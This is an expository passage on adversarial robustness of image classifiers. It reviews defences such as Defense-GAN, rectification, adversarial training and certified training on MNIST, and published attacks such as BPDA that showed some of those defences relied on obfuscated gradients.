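The denominator appears to be the whole test set, including the 9.67% of images that the classifier still labelled correctly after PGD. Including them hardly affects the result, because the attack was strong. Even if all of them stayed correct, the defence gave the right label to at least 98% of the other images. The lack of a clean accuracy figure for the defended model matters more. The comparison with other defences lists 99.10% for all of them, which is the undefended figure, so it does not show how much the denoiser reduces accuracy on unmodified images.

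### Attacking the attacked image again

Morimoto and colleagues, writing in January 2026, aimed at repair from the start, which they call rectification. They give the example of a car that meets a tampered stop sign. Rejecting the image does not help, because the car has to know that it should stop.

Their method attacks the attacked image a second time. Most attacks keep the change small, so they tend to leave the image just across the boundary between the right label and a wrong one. The rectifier follows the gradient that makes the current, wrong label less likely, stops as soon as the label changes, and returns the new label. In its simplest form, it computes the FGSM direction once and increases the step size until the label changes. If the image lies close to the boundary it crossed, the easiest way out of the wrong class usually leads back to the right one.

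The attackers in this study knew at most the classifier and did not account for the rectifier. For each of seven attacks, Morimoto and colleagues selected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. Accuracy on this set is therefore 100% before the attack and 0% after it, so the share of labels that the method restores equals the recovered fraction. On MNIST, the FGSM version of the method restored 99.9% of labels after FGSM, 100.0% after C&W and 93.8% after LocalSearch, an attack that changes a few pixels at a time and does not try to stay near the boundary.

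These figures include no clean images. The method cannot handle clean images alone, because it keeps going until the label changes and so turns a correctly labelled clean image into an error. It needs a detector that passes on only attacked images. Morimoto and colleagues combined it with an existing detector in four versions. On MNIST, average accuracy after four attacks was then 90.2% to 97.8%, and clean accuracy was 82.7% to 91.9%. In most combinations the system again did better on attacked images than on clean ones, this time because of false alarms. The detectors in these combinations wrongly flagged 8% to 17% of clean images, while MagNet's detectors each rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation images.

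Recovery also depends on where the attack leaves the image. When a targeted FGSM attack aimed for the classifier's second choice, the rectifier restored 99.0% of the MNIST labels. When it aimed for the fifth choice, this fell to 17.2%, because the nearest decision boundary often led into a third class. These fifth-choice images were a mean L2 distance of 12.6 from the originals, far enough that many may no longer have looked like the original digit. The C&W attack reached the fifth choice with a mean distance of only 2.0, and the rectifier still restored 94.8%. An attacker who knew about the rectifier could keep the change moderate and raise κ to push the image further past the boundary, but Morimoto and colleagues did not test this.

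## Defense-GAN: a defence that misled gradient-based attacks

APE-GAN cleaned an image in a single pass through a generator, so Carlini and Wagner could compute gradients through the generator and the classifier together. Defense-GAN replaced that pass with a search, which is much harder to differentiate. Samangouei and colleagues published it in 2018 and, unlike MagNet's designers, claimed that it withstood an attacker who knew every detail of the defence. In their tests against such an attacker, the defended classifiers still labelled between 91.6% and 98.9% of attacked MNIST images correctly. Other researchers later lowered the accuracy to 55%, and then to 3%.

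### Replacing an image with the nearest generated one

A generator G turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image. Samangouei and colleagues trained theirs on unmodified digits, so that it would produce images resembling them. To classify an image x, the defence looks for the code whose generated image is closest to x:

z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. As with MagNet, the hope is that a network trained only on clean digits cannot reproduce adversarial noise and so removes it.

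No formula gives z*, so the defence approximates it by gradient descent. Starting from each of R random codes, it takes L steps to reduce the distance, and it keeps the closest image from all the runs. The main experiments used L = 200 and R = 10.

The number of search steps and the number of starts both affect accuracy. In one test, the attacker ran FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on a substitute classifier. With 100 steps and a single start, the defended model's accuracy was 70.4% on clean images and 53.3% on attacked ones. With 20 starts, these figures rose to 99.7% and 94.6%. With ten starts, increasing the number of steps from 25 to 1,600 raised clean accuracy from 92.7% to 99.6%. Accuracy after the attack peaked at 93.3% with 400 steps and fell to 90.8% with 1,600, because a long search begins to reproduce the attacker's noise too.

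### The reported accuracies

Samangouei and colleagues ran the white-box tests on four classifiers with different architectures, using all 10,000 MNIST test images. They also gave the attacker the random starting codes. FGSM had an L∞ budget of 0.3, while the C&W attack minimised the L2 distance with no upper limit.

| Classifier | Clean, undefended | FGSM, undefended | FGSM, Defense-GAN | C&W, undefended | C&W, Defense-GAN |
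|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.7% | 21.7% | 98.8% | 14.1% | 98.9% |
| B | 96.2% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 3.2% | 91.6% |
| C | 99.6% | 33.1% | 98.9% | 12.6% | 98.9% |
| D | 99.2% | 3.8% | 98.0% | 3.2% | 98.3% |

The recovered fraction is between 0.95 and 0.99 in all eight cases. Defense-GAN rejected no images in these tests, so the fraction counts only correct labels, whereas many of MagNet's successes were rejected images.

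Even on undefended classifier A, the C&W attack left 14.1% of images correctly labelled, which looks odd for an attack with no distance limit. Samangouei and colleagues fixed the constant c at 100 instead of searching for a good value, and ran the attack for only 100 iterations, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 against MagNet.

### Why the gradients were useless

To attack the whole system, an attacker needs to know how a change in x affects the classifier's output. The generator and the classifier are ordinary networks and cause no difficulty. The problem is how z* depends on x. Each step of the search, with step size η, computes

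zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖₂²

so x affects the result at every step. An attacker can "unroll" the search, treating its 200 steps as one very deep network, and apply the chain rule to all of them. The effect of x on an early step then passes through all the later ones, and each of these multiplies it by a matrix. If each multiplication shrinks the effect by 10%, less than a billionth of the first step's contribution remains at the end. If each enlarges it by 10%, the contribution grows more than a hundred million times. There is also a choice between the ten starts. A tiny change in x can make a different start the best one, and the output then jumps.

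Samangouei and colleagues considered this difficulty an advantage of their method. They pointed out that classifier A's accuracy under white-box FGSM was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200. Some of that gain is probably unrelated to the attack, since a longer search also improves accuracy on clean images. The rest could come from better purification or from gradients that are less useful to the attacker, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

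Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined this kind of failure across many defences. They use the term obfuscated gradients for gradient masking that follows from how a defence is built, and they found three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, either because the defence contains an operation such as rounding or because of numerical errors.
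- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices, so a gradient from one run may not suit the next.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence repeatedly feeds the output of one computation into another, as Defense-GAN's search does.

### Going around the purifier with BPDA

Athalye and colleagues' answer to a purifier without usable gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier's output. By the chain rule,

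∇ₓ f(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇f(g(x))

Here ∇f(g(x)) is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which is easy to compute. J(x) contains the derivative of every purified pixel with respect to every original pixel, and this is the part that the defence makes useless. However, a purifier has to return an image similar to its input, or the classifier would fail on clean images too. So g(x) ≈ x, and the derivative of x with respect to itself is the identity matrix. Using that in place of J(x) gives

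∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(g(x))

At each step, the attacker runs the real purifier, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and uses that gradient to change the unpurified image, so the attack never has to differentiate the purifier.

This is an approximation, because two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. For rounding, BPDA replaces a slope of 0 with the identity's slope of 1, which is more useful to an attacker because a rounded pixel follows the original over larger changes. Each step is still slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps.

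BPDA also works with other smooth approximations of g, but the attacker should use them only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in the forward pass too made the attack completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a purifier that replaces an image with a more probable one nearby.

BPDA can also weaken an attack if the evaluator uses it in the wrong place. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence whose test code applied BPDA to a transformation that did not need it. Removing BPDA from that one line reduced the accuracy to 0%. The designers then added a component to the defence, but the new test code lacked BPDA where it was needed, and adding it broke the new version. A problem was already evident from the published results, which included over 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ budget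 of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than random guessing (about 10%).

### 55% in practice, 0% in principle

Athalye and colleagues tested Defense-GAN on MNIST with a generator they trained themselves and a classifier with a clean accuracy of 99.3%. They divided L2 distances by the number of pixels, 784, so their budget of 0.005 is an ordinary L2 distance of about 3.9. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average distance of 1.45. Using BPDA within their budget, they reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%.

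They also tried to avoid the search by looking for adversarial images among the generator's own outputs:

minimise over z: ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z))

The two terms have the same roles as in the C&W attack. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. This search always succeeded, at a mean distance of about 2.1, which is 1.46 times the distance needed to fool the undefended classifier.

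A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such an image unchanged, because the closest generated image to G(z) is G(z) itself. The classifier would then mislabel it, and accuracy would be 0%. The real defence starts its search from random codes, stops after a fixed number of steps and usually ends at a slightly different image. The classifier often labels that image correctly, so this second attack failed in practice.

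Defense-GAN relies on the assumption that a generator trained on clean digits cannot produce adversarial images, but this result shows that it can. The remaining protection came from errors in the search, so improving the search would make the defence more vulnerable to this attack.

### Later attacks on Defense-GAN

The search errors protected Defense-GAN only against attackers who ignored them. Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, also looked for adversarial images among the generator's outputs, but they required each image to remain adversarial after small random shifts. A 2019 revision of their paper gives the attack as

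maximise over z: the average over τ of loss( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖₂ ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here τ is random noise, σ sets the size of the shift, and the loss is large when the classifier is confidently wrong. The attack averages over 100 draws of τ at each step. If the classifier mislabels most images in a small region around G(z), it will probably also mislabel the image that Defense-GAN's search returns.

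On the MNIST test set, this attack reduced accuracy to 3% when Defense-GAN used Athalye and colleagues' settings of 20,000 search steps and 20 starts, and to 5% with the original 200 steps and ten starts. The shorter search gives more variable results, so Jalal and colleagues tried six larger values of σ. Making several attempts against a randomised defence may have helped the attack a little.

The 5% is the better measure of the defence as published, because it was obtained with the original search settings. It also contradicts the original C&W results, which had no distance limit, so an attack with an L2 distance of at most 4.0 is well within their threat model. Neither the 3% nor the 5% applies to the FGSM results, which allow each pixel to change by at most 0.3, because an image within an L2 distance of 4.0 can exceed that limit. At an L∞ budget of 0.3, with 200 steps and ten starts,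 the lowest accuracy that Samangouei and colleagues report is 88.4%. That figure comes from a one-step attack computed on a substitute classifier, and probably greatly overestimates robust accuracy.

Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, offer an explanation for BPDA's limited success. By treating the purifier as the identity, BPDA assumes that the adversarial image is close to something the generator can produce. This assumption is less accurate for a generator with a short latent code. Chen and colleagues instead ran the search to its end and differentiated through only the last five steps, which avoids the very long chain of multiplications.

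| Length of latent code | Mean L2 distance, BPDA | Mean L2 distance, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

These pixels range from −1 to 1, so the distances are twice as large as on the usual scale. The classifier only had to distinguish 3s from 5s, which also makes the distances a poor guide to the ten-digit task. The comparison between the attacks is still useful because both faced the same defence.

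Chen and colleagues also found that many of the images Defense-GAN produced from their adversarial inputs were ambiguous shapes that did not belong to any class. Some of the generator's latent codes evidently do not correspond to real digits, and restricting the search to typical codes did not solve the problem. They still considered the protection comparable to that of adversarial training. Defense-GAN may therefore retain some robustness at distances smaller than the 4.0 that Jalal and colleagues allowed.

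### Seven of nine defences

Defense-GAN was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues studied, all from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Eight came with claims of white-box robustness but no mathematical proof. The ninth, local intrinsic dimensionality, was a method for detecting adversarial examples, and its designers did not intend it as a defence. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives accuracy after Athalye and colleagues' attacks. Where the designers had combined a method with adversarial training, it shows the method alone.

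| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Input transformations | shattered | ImageNet | L2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | shattered | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | L∞ 0.031 | 0% |
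| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | L2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.031 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 0.015 | 15% |

Several designers had tried to attack their own defences, but with methods that suffered from the same gradient problem. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers measured 50% accuracy under an attack they built for this format, but BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80%, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

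The paper that proposed random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Averaging gradients over the random choices reduced the accuracy to 0%.

Defense-GAN has the highest accuracy in the table, but it is the only defence tested on MNIST, which is much easier than the other two datasets. Athalye and colleagues counted it as only partly broken, before Jalal and colleagues reported 3% accuracy.

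### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. Each conflicts with what a well-functioning attack should achieve.

1. A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. Many small steps can reach any image that one large step can, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
2. A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker knows everything that the black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack.
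3. An attack with no distance limit fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could simply substitute an image of another class.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Trying 100,000 random changes is a crude method, and useful gradients should do better.
5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate. Every change that a smaller budget allows is still available.

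The original Defense-GAN results show at least two of these signs. On classifier A, accuracy was 98.8% after white-box FGSM, but 93.1% and 91.4% after FGSM computed on two substitute classifiers. The black-box attack was stronger in all eight pairings of classifier and substitute, by 5.0 to 7.4 percentage points. The C&W attack left more than 90% of images correctly labelled even though it had no distance limit. It also caused no more errors than one-step FGSM on three of the four classifiers, although the two attacks measure distance differently. A reader could therefore have concluded from the paper's tables that its white-box attacks were not working properly.

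### What passing the checks leaves open

These signs are evidence of masking, but their absence does not prove that the gradients are reliable. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. Later papers nevertheless treated it as a checklist and claimed that a defence with none of the five signs did not depend on masking.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a network and learns how strong the noise should be. According to the paper that introduced it, the method shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet, using adversarial training for both. Under PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 50.9% without noise and 60.6% with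 one version of it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with that version fell to 44.5%, lower than without noise, so the noise had made the network less robust.

Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks of two architectures, and all of them did worse than their noise-free counterparts under PGD with averaged gradients. The noise probably passed the checks because it made the gradients less accurate but still useful. PGD can then still outperform FGSM, and larger budgets can still cause more errors, even though every measured accuracy is too high. The researchers recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, but note that this may not catch every case either.

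Papers continue to draw the stronger conclusion. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports similar success rates for gradient-based, gradient-free and black-box attacks, and takes this to indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Similar rates would also appear if all the attacks were weak against the defence. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, is more cautious. It reports that attacks transferred from other models had almost no effect on the detector, while white-box attacks had a strong effect. The paper calls this inconsistent with obfuscated gradients, but leaves a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

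A more direct check is to test whether an attack needs the defence's gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested this on a purifier that compresses and reconstructs images. Accuracy after the attack was comparable when random noise replaced the purifier's gradient, so the real gradient had been of little use to the attacker. The purifier's apparent robustness was therefore due to gradient masking.

Masking can also occur in a model with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found it in ordinary networks trained on images of ballots. The networks were often so confident that the computer rounded their two output probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, and the gradient became zero. A modified loss function solved the problem. In a recovery measurement, such an error would make the undefended model look more resistant than it is, and the recovered fraction would be calculated from the wrong baseline.

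## Adversarial training on MNIST: a result that held, and its limits

Only two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined showed no masked gradients. Both used adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Mądry and colleagues developed the standard version and applied it to MNIST. Other researchers then attacked one of their networks for almost four years at an L∞ budget of 0.3. The lowest accuracy anyone reported was 88.00%, less than two percentage points below the first white-box estimate with restarts. The network is much less accurate when images are changed in other ways, and even its L∞ result depends heavily on MNIST's pixels being nearly black and white.

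### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum of J(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. If the maximum loss over all allowed changes to an image is small enough, no attack limited to those changes can make the network mislabel it.

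Computing the inner maximum exactly is too slow for training, so PGD approximates it. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, the training loop has four steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run 40 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.01 against the current network, keeping θ fixed.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ on the attacked images and update θ as in ordinary training.
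4. Go on to the next batch. When an image comes up again, attack it afresh from a new random point, because the network has changed.

The third step treats the attacked images as fixed, although they depend on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, at the true maximum, a step that lowers the loss on the attacked image also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not quite hold, since the network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

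The attack used for training has to be strong. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle the narrow set of images that FGSM produces but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify clean digits.

The final network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, this design had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, which fell to 6.4% after FGSM at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training raised the accuracy after FGSM to 95.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

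### Almost four years of public attacks

*mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also made a network a public target. Anyone could submit an altered copy of the 10,000 test images, with each pixel within 0.3 of its original value, and the researchers ran the network on it. They kept the parameters secret until October 2017, and the best attack in that period reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%. They then released the parameters and began a list of white-box attacks, some of which are in the table.

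| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FGSM | 96.36% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| October 2019 | First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients | 88.32% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
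| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The lowest known accuracy under attack was 88.79% in 2018. Over the next three years, new attacks lowered it to 88.00%, a difference of 79 images out of 10,000. That was still the lowest entry when the organisers stopped accepting submissions in May 2022. The original paper reported 89.3%, probably for another copy of the network.

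### Why the estimate fell so slowly

Adversarial training builds the defence into the classifier's own parameters, whereas MagNet and Defense-GAN put an extra component in front of the classifier. An ordinary white-box PGD attack on an adversarially trained network therefore targets the complete defended system. This made the first evaluation close to an adaptive one, and it also used many steps and restarts.

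Attackers also had little room to improve on PGD. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points within the budget, but with very similar losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much better points. The later entries fit this conjecture fairly well, since they found better points for only 162 more images than PGD with 50 restarts.

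Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients, provides a separate check. When it was added to the list, it fooled the model on seven more images than the best earlier attack. A black-box attack that does better than white-box ones is a warning sign of masked gradients, but the margin here was only 0.07 points, compared with 5 to 7 points for Defense-GAN. Masking is therefore unlikely to account for much of the 88%, though that figure is still only an upper estimate of the model's robustness.

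### The same network under L2 and L0

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, attacked the trained network from the challenge under three distance measures. For each image they ran many attacks and kept the smallest change that caused an error. The table gives accuracy under a fixed limit on the size of the change and, in brackets, the median size of the smallest change found. ABS is their own model, and "rounded" means the model first sets every pixel to 0 or 1.

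| Model | Clean | L∞, ε = 0.3 | L2, ε = 1.5 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Ordinary network, rounded | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Adversarially trained network | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| ABS, rounded | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

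The L0 attack could fool the adversarially trained network on half the images by changing four pixels, but had to change nine to fool the undefended network as often. The attack adds random black and white pixels until the predicted label changes, then restores them one at a time as long as the image still fools the network.

Schott and colleagues write that the L2 changes needed to fool the adversarially trained network are also as small as for an undefended network. That is roughly true of the medians, which were 1.4 for the adversarially trained network and 1.1 for the undefended one. But at a budget of 1.5, the adversarially trained network still had an accuracy of 35%, compared with 8% for the undefended one.

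The challenge covered only L∞ changes, so none of this refutes its 88% figure, but it does contradict another result in the original paper. Mądry and colleagues had attacked their network with an L2 version of PGD and reported quite good accuracy even at a distance of 4.5. In the later tests, a similar L2 attack again did badly, leaving 88% accuracy at a distance of 1.5, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, left 37%. The black-box attack beat the white-box one by 51 points, which strongly suggests masked gradients that misled L2 attacks, even though the same network's gradients were useful for L∞ attacks.

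Even within L∞, the ranking of defences depends on the perturbation budget. Adversarial training does best at 0.3, the value used in training, but its accuracy drops sharply just above that. Schott and colleagues note that the rounded ABS model would have been well ahead at 0.35.

### Analysis by synthesis

ABS stands for analysis by synthesis, which means classifying an image by trying to recreate it. Schott and colleagues trained ten generative models, one for each digit, on images of that digit alone. To classify x, the method asks how well each model can reproduce it. Leaving out constants, the score for digit c is

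score(c) = maximum over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z) ]

G_c(z) is the image that the model for digit c generates from the latent code z, σ is a fixed constant, and the penalty is large for unusual codes. For each digit, the method tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. It then predicts the digit with the highest score.

This resembles Defense-GAN's search, but Defense-GAN has one generator for all digits and passes the result to an ordinary classifier, which is as easy to fool as before. ABS has no such classifier. Its scores depend on the L2 distance between x and the generated images, so a small L2 change to x can alter them only slightly. Schott and colleagues use this to derive a minimum L2 distance that any successful attack must cover, which averages 0.69 across the test images. The guarantee assumes that the search finds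 the best code, which they consider nearly true in practice.

They also acknowledge that the search prevents attackers from computing gradients, which "might give the model an unfair advantage". To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, ran attacks that need only labels, and designed an attack that moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction of another digit. At an L2 distance of 1.5, accuracy was 85% under this last attack and 80% under all the attacks combined. The evaluation was unusually thorough for its time, but the 80% figure has not been tested by years of public attacks, as the 88% figure has. The method also scales poorly. A first version for CIFAR-10 reached only 54% clean accuracy.

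Schott and colleagues would call MNIST solved if a model had an accuracy of at least 99% and its adversarial examples began to look to people as though they could belong to either class. The adversarially trained network narrowly misses 99% and clearly fails the second condition, because the changes that fool it are visible but do not resemble another digit. It also classifies some noise-like images as digits with high confidence. Their own model, ABS, reaches 99.0%, and many of its adversarial examples look like something between two digits, but they still concluded that MNIST was unsolved.

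### Thresholds and nearly binary pixels

Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, with grey values mainly at the edges of strokes. A defender can therefore resist L∞ attacks simply by setting every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1. This removes any change smaller than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel.

Take three pixels with the values 0, 1 and 0.4.

| | Black pixel | White pixel | Grey pixel | After the threshold |
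|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0, 1, 0 |
| L∞ attack with ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Attack on the black pixel only | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1, 1, 0 |

The L∞ attack moves all three pixels by the full budget, but only the grey one crosses the threshold. Its L2 length is √(3 × 0.3²), or 0.52. The second attack changes only the black pixel and flips it, with a smaller L2 length of 0.5 and an L0 distance of 1. The threshold therefore helps against many small changes but does little against a few large ones. With an L2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can flip nine black pixels, since 9 × 0.5² = 1.5², and flipping a grey pixel takes a smaller change.

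This matches the results for the ordinary network with rounded pixels, which scored 64% under L∞ and 3% under L2. Schott and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does not do much better than rounding. Both methods have an L∞ median of 0.34, which supports this conclusion, but adversarial training is 24 points ahead at ε = 0.3.

Adversarial training also produces thresholds that nobody designed into the network. Mądry and colleagues found that their network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for each pixel x, with constants α and β. With α = 1, the output for any pixel darker than β − ε stays at zero whatever the attacker does within the budget ε. The gradient for that pixel is also zero, which may be why the L2 gradient attacks did so badly.

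Thresholds of this kind were not enough by themselves. When the researchers built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. These filters still pass on changes to bright pixels, whereas full rounding removes those changes too, which may partly explain why the rounded network kept 64%.

### How the pixel values change measured robustness

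If nearly binary pixels make MNIST easy to defend, robustness should fall when the digits become greyer. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* by blurring the strokes to different degrees while keeping the digits easy to read. They trained new networks for each degree of blur and tested them on images with the same blur.

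With ordinary training, clean accuracy hardly changed between versions of MNIST. With adversarial training, accuracy after PGD at ε = 0.3 was almost equal to clean accuracy on digits made of pure black and white, but it fell markedly as the blur increased. A training method with a provable robustness guarantee showed the same pattern, limiting the error under attack to 3.00% on black-and-white digits but only to 37.70% on the original MNIST.

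Ding and colleagues also did the reverse with CIFAR-10, pushing the colour values of its photographs towards 0 and 1. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the accuracy of adversarially trained networks after a PGD attack rose from 43.2% to 79.7%, while their clean accuracy fell from 85.4% to 80.0%.

In another comparison, one set of networks used the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST, and the other used only black-and-white outlines of the same items, produced with an edge detector.

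| Dataset | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | After PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% |
| Outlines only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% |

The outlines contain less information and are harder to classify, yet accuracy after the attack is 21 points higher. A dataset can therefore be harder to classify than MNIST and still be just as easy to defend. An evaluator who wants a more demanding test than MNIST has to consider the pixel values as well as how hard the images are to classify.

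The exact cause is less clear. Letting pixel values go below 0 or above 1 gave the attacker more room but made no noticeable difference. Images of different classes are further apart when their pixels are black and white. Ding and colleagues rescaled three versions of MNIST to the same average distance between classes, and the robustness scores still ranged from 91.3% for blurred digits to 98.6% for black-and-white ones.

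Photographs contain many intermediate values, so a threshold would destroy much of the picture. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after PGD at 8/255, about a tenth of the MNIST budget. A good result on digits is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs. Ding and colleagues found that, even among photographs, making the images brighter or darker changed how robust the trained network was.

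### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a program called a verifier proves that the network gives the right label under every allowed change. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

Interval bound propagation is a simple way to obtain such proofs. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and works out the possible range after each layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) illustrates it with a tiny network, y = 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), whose inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum is between −2 and 2, so the maximum is between 0 and 2, and so is y. This proves that y is never negative, without testing individual inputs. For a classifier, the proof succeeds if the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class.

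The ranges are often too wide because the method ignores how values depend on each other. For x₁ − x₁, it gives a range from −2 to 2, although the result is always 0. A failed proof therefore does not mean an adversarial example exists. Stronger verifiers split the problem into many cases, which can take a very long time. Mao and colleagues report an adversarially trained MNIST network with 93.83% accuracy at ε = 0.3 after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Its certified accuracy is listed as about 0% because the verifier could not finish a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

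Certified training makes a network's robustness easier to prove by minimising a calculated upper bound on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss that an attack finds, which is at most the worst-case loss, and recent methods combine the two. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports the highest certified MNIST accuracy found at ε = 0.3, which is 93.98%. The network's accuracy is 98.85% on clean images and 94.64% after AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy must lie between 93.98% and 94.64%, so it is certainly more robust at this budget than the challenge network, whose robust accuracy is at most 88.00%.

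The lead over other certified methods is too small to matter. The next best result Melis and colleagues list is 93.95%, a difference of three images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. On CIFAR-10, tuning on separate images always gave worse results. Tuning on the test set doesn't invalidate the proofs for the images they cover, but it can make the certified percentage higher than it would be on new images.

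A better verifier raises the lower bound on robust accuracy, just as a better attack reduces the upper bound. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) applied a tighter verifier to four existing MNIST networks at ε = 0.2 and certified two to five more of the same 300 images.

Certified accuracy is far lower on photographs. The method of Melis and colleagues certified 35.84% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of only 53.69%.

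### When the digit itself changes

Both the attacks and the proofs assume that the original label remains correct for every change within the budget. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* by looking for changes within the budget that make a person see a different digit while the network keeps the original label. The network is then wrong, but a standard evaluation counts its answer as correct.

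To find such changes automatically, they searched for the training image of another digit that was most similar to a test image after small shifts and rotations, then altered the test image to look more like it. They did this for 100 random test images under each distance. One of them also altered 50 images by hand, in an editor that enforced the budget.

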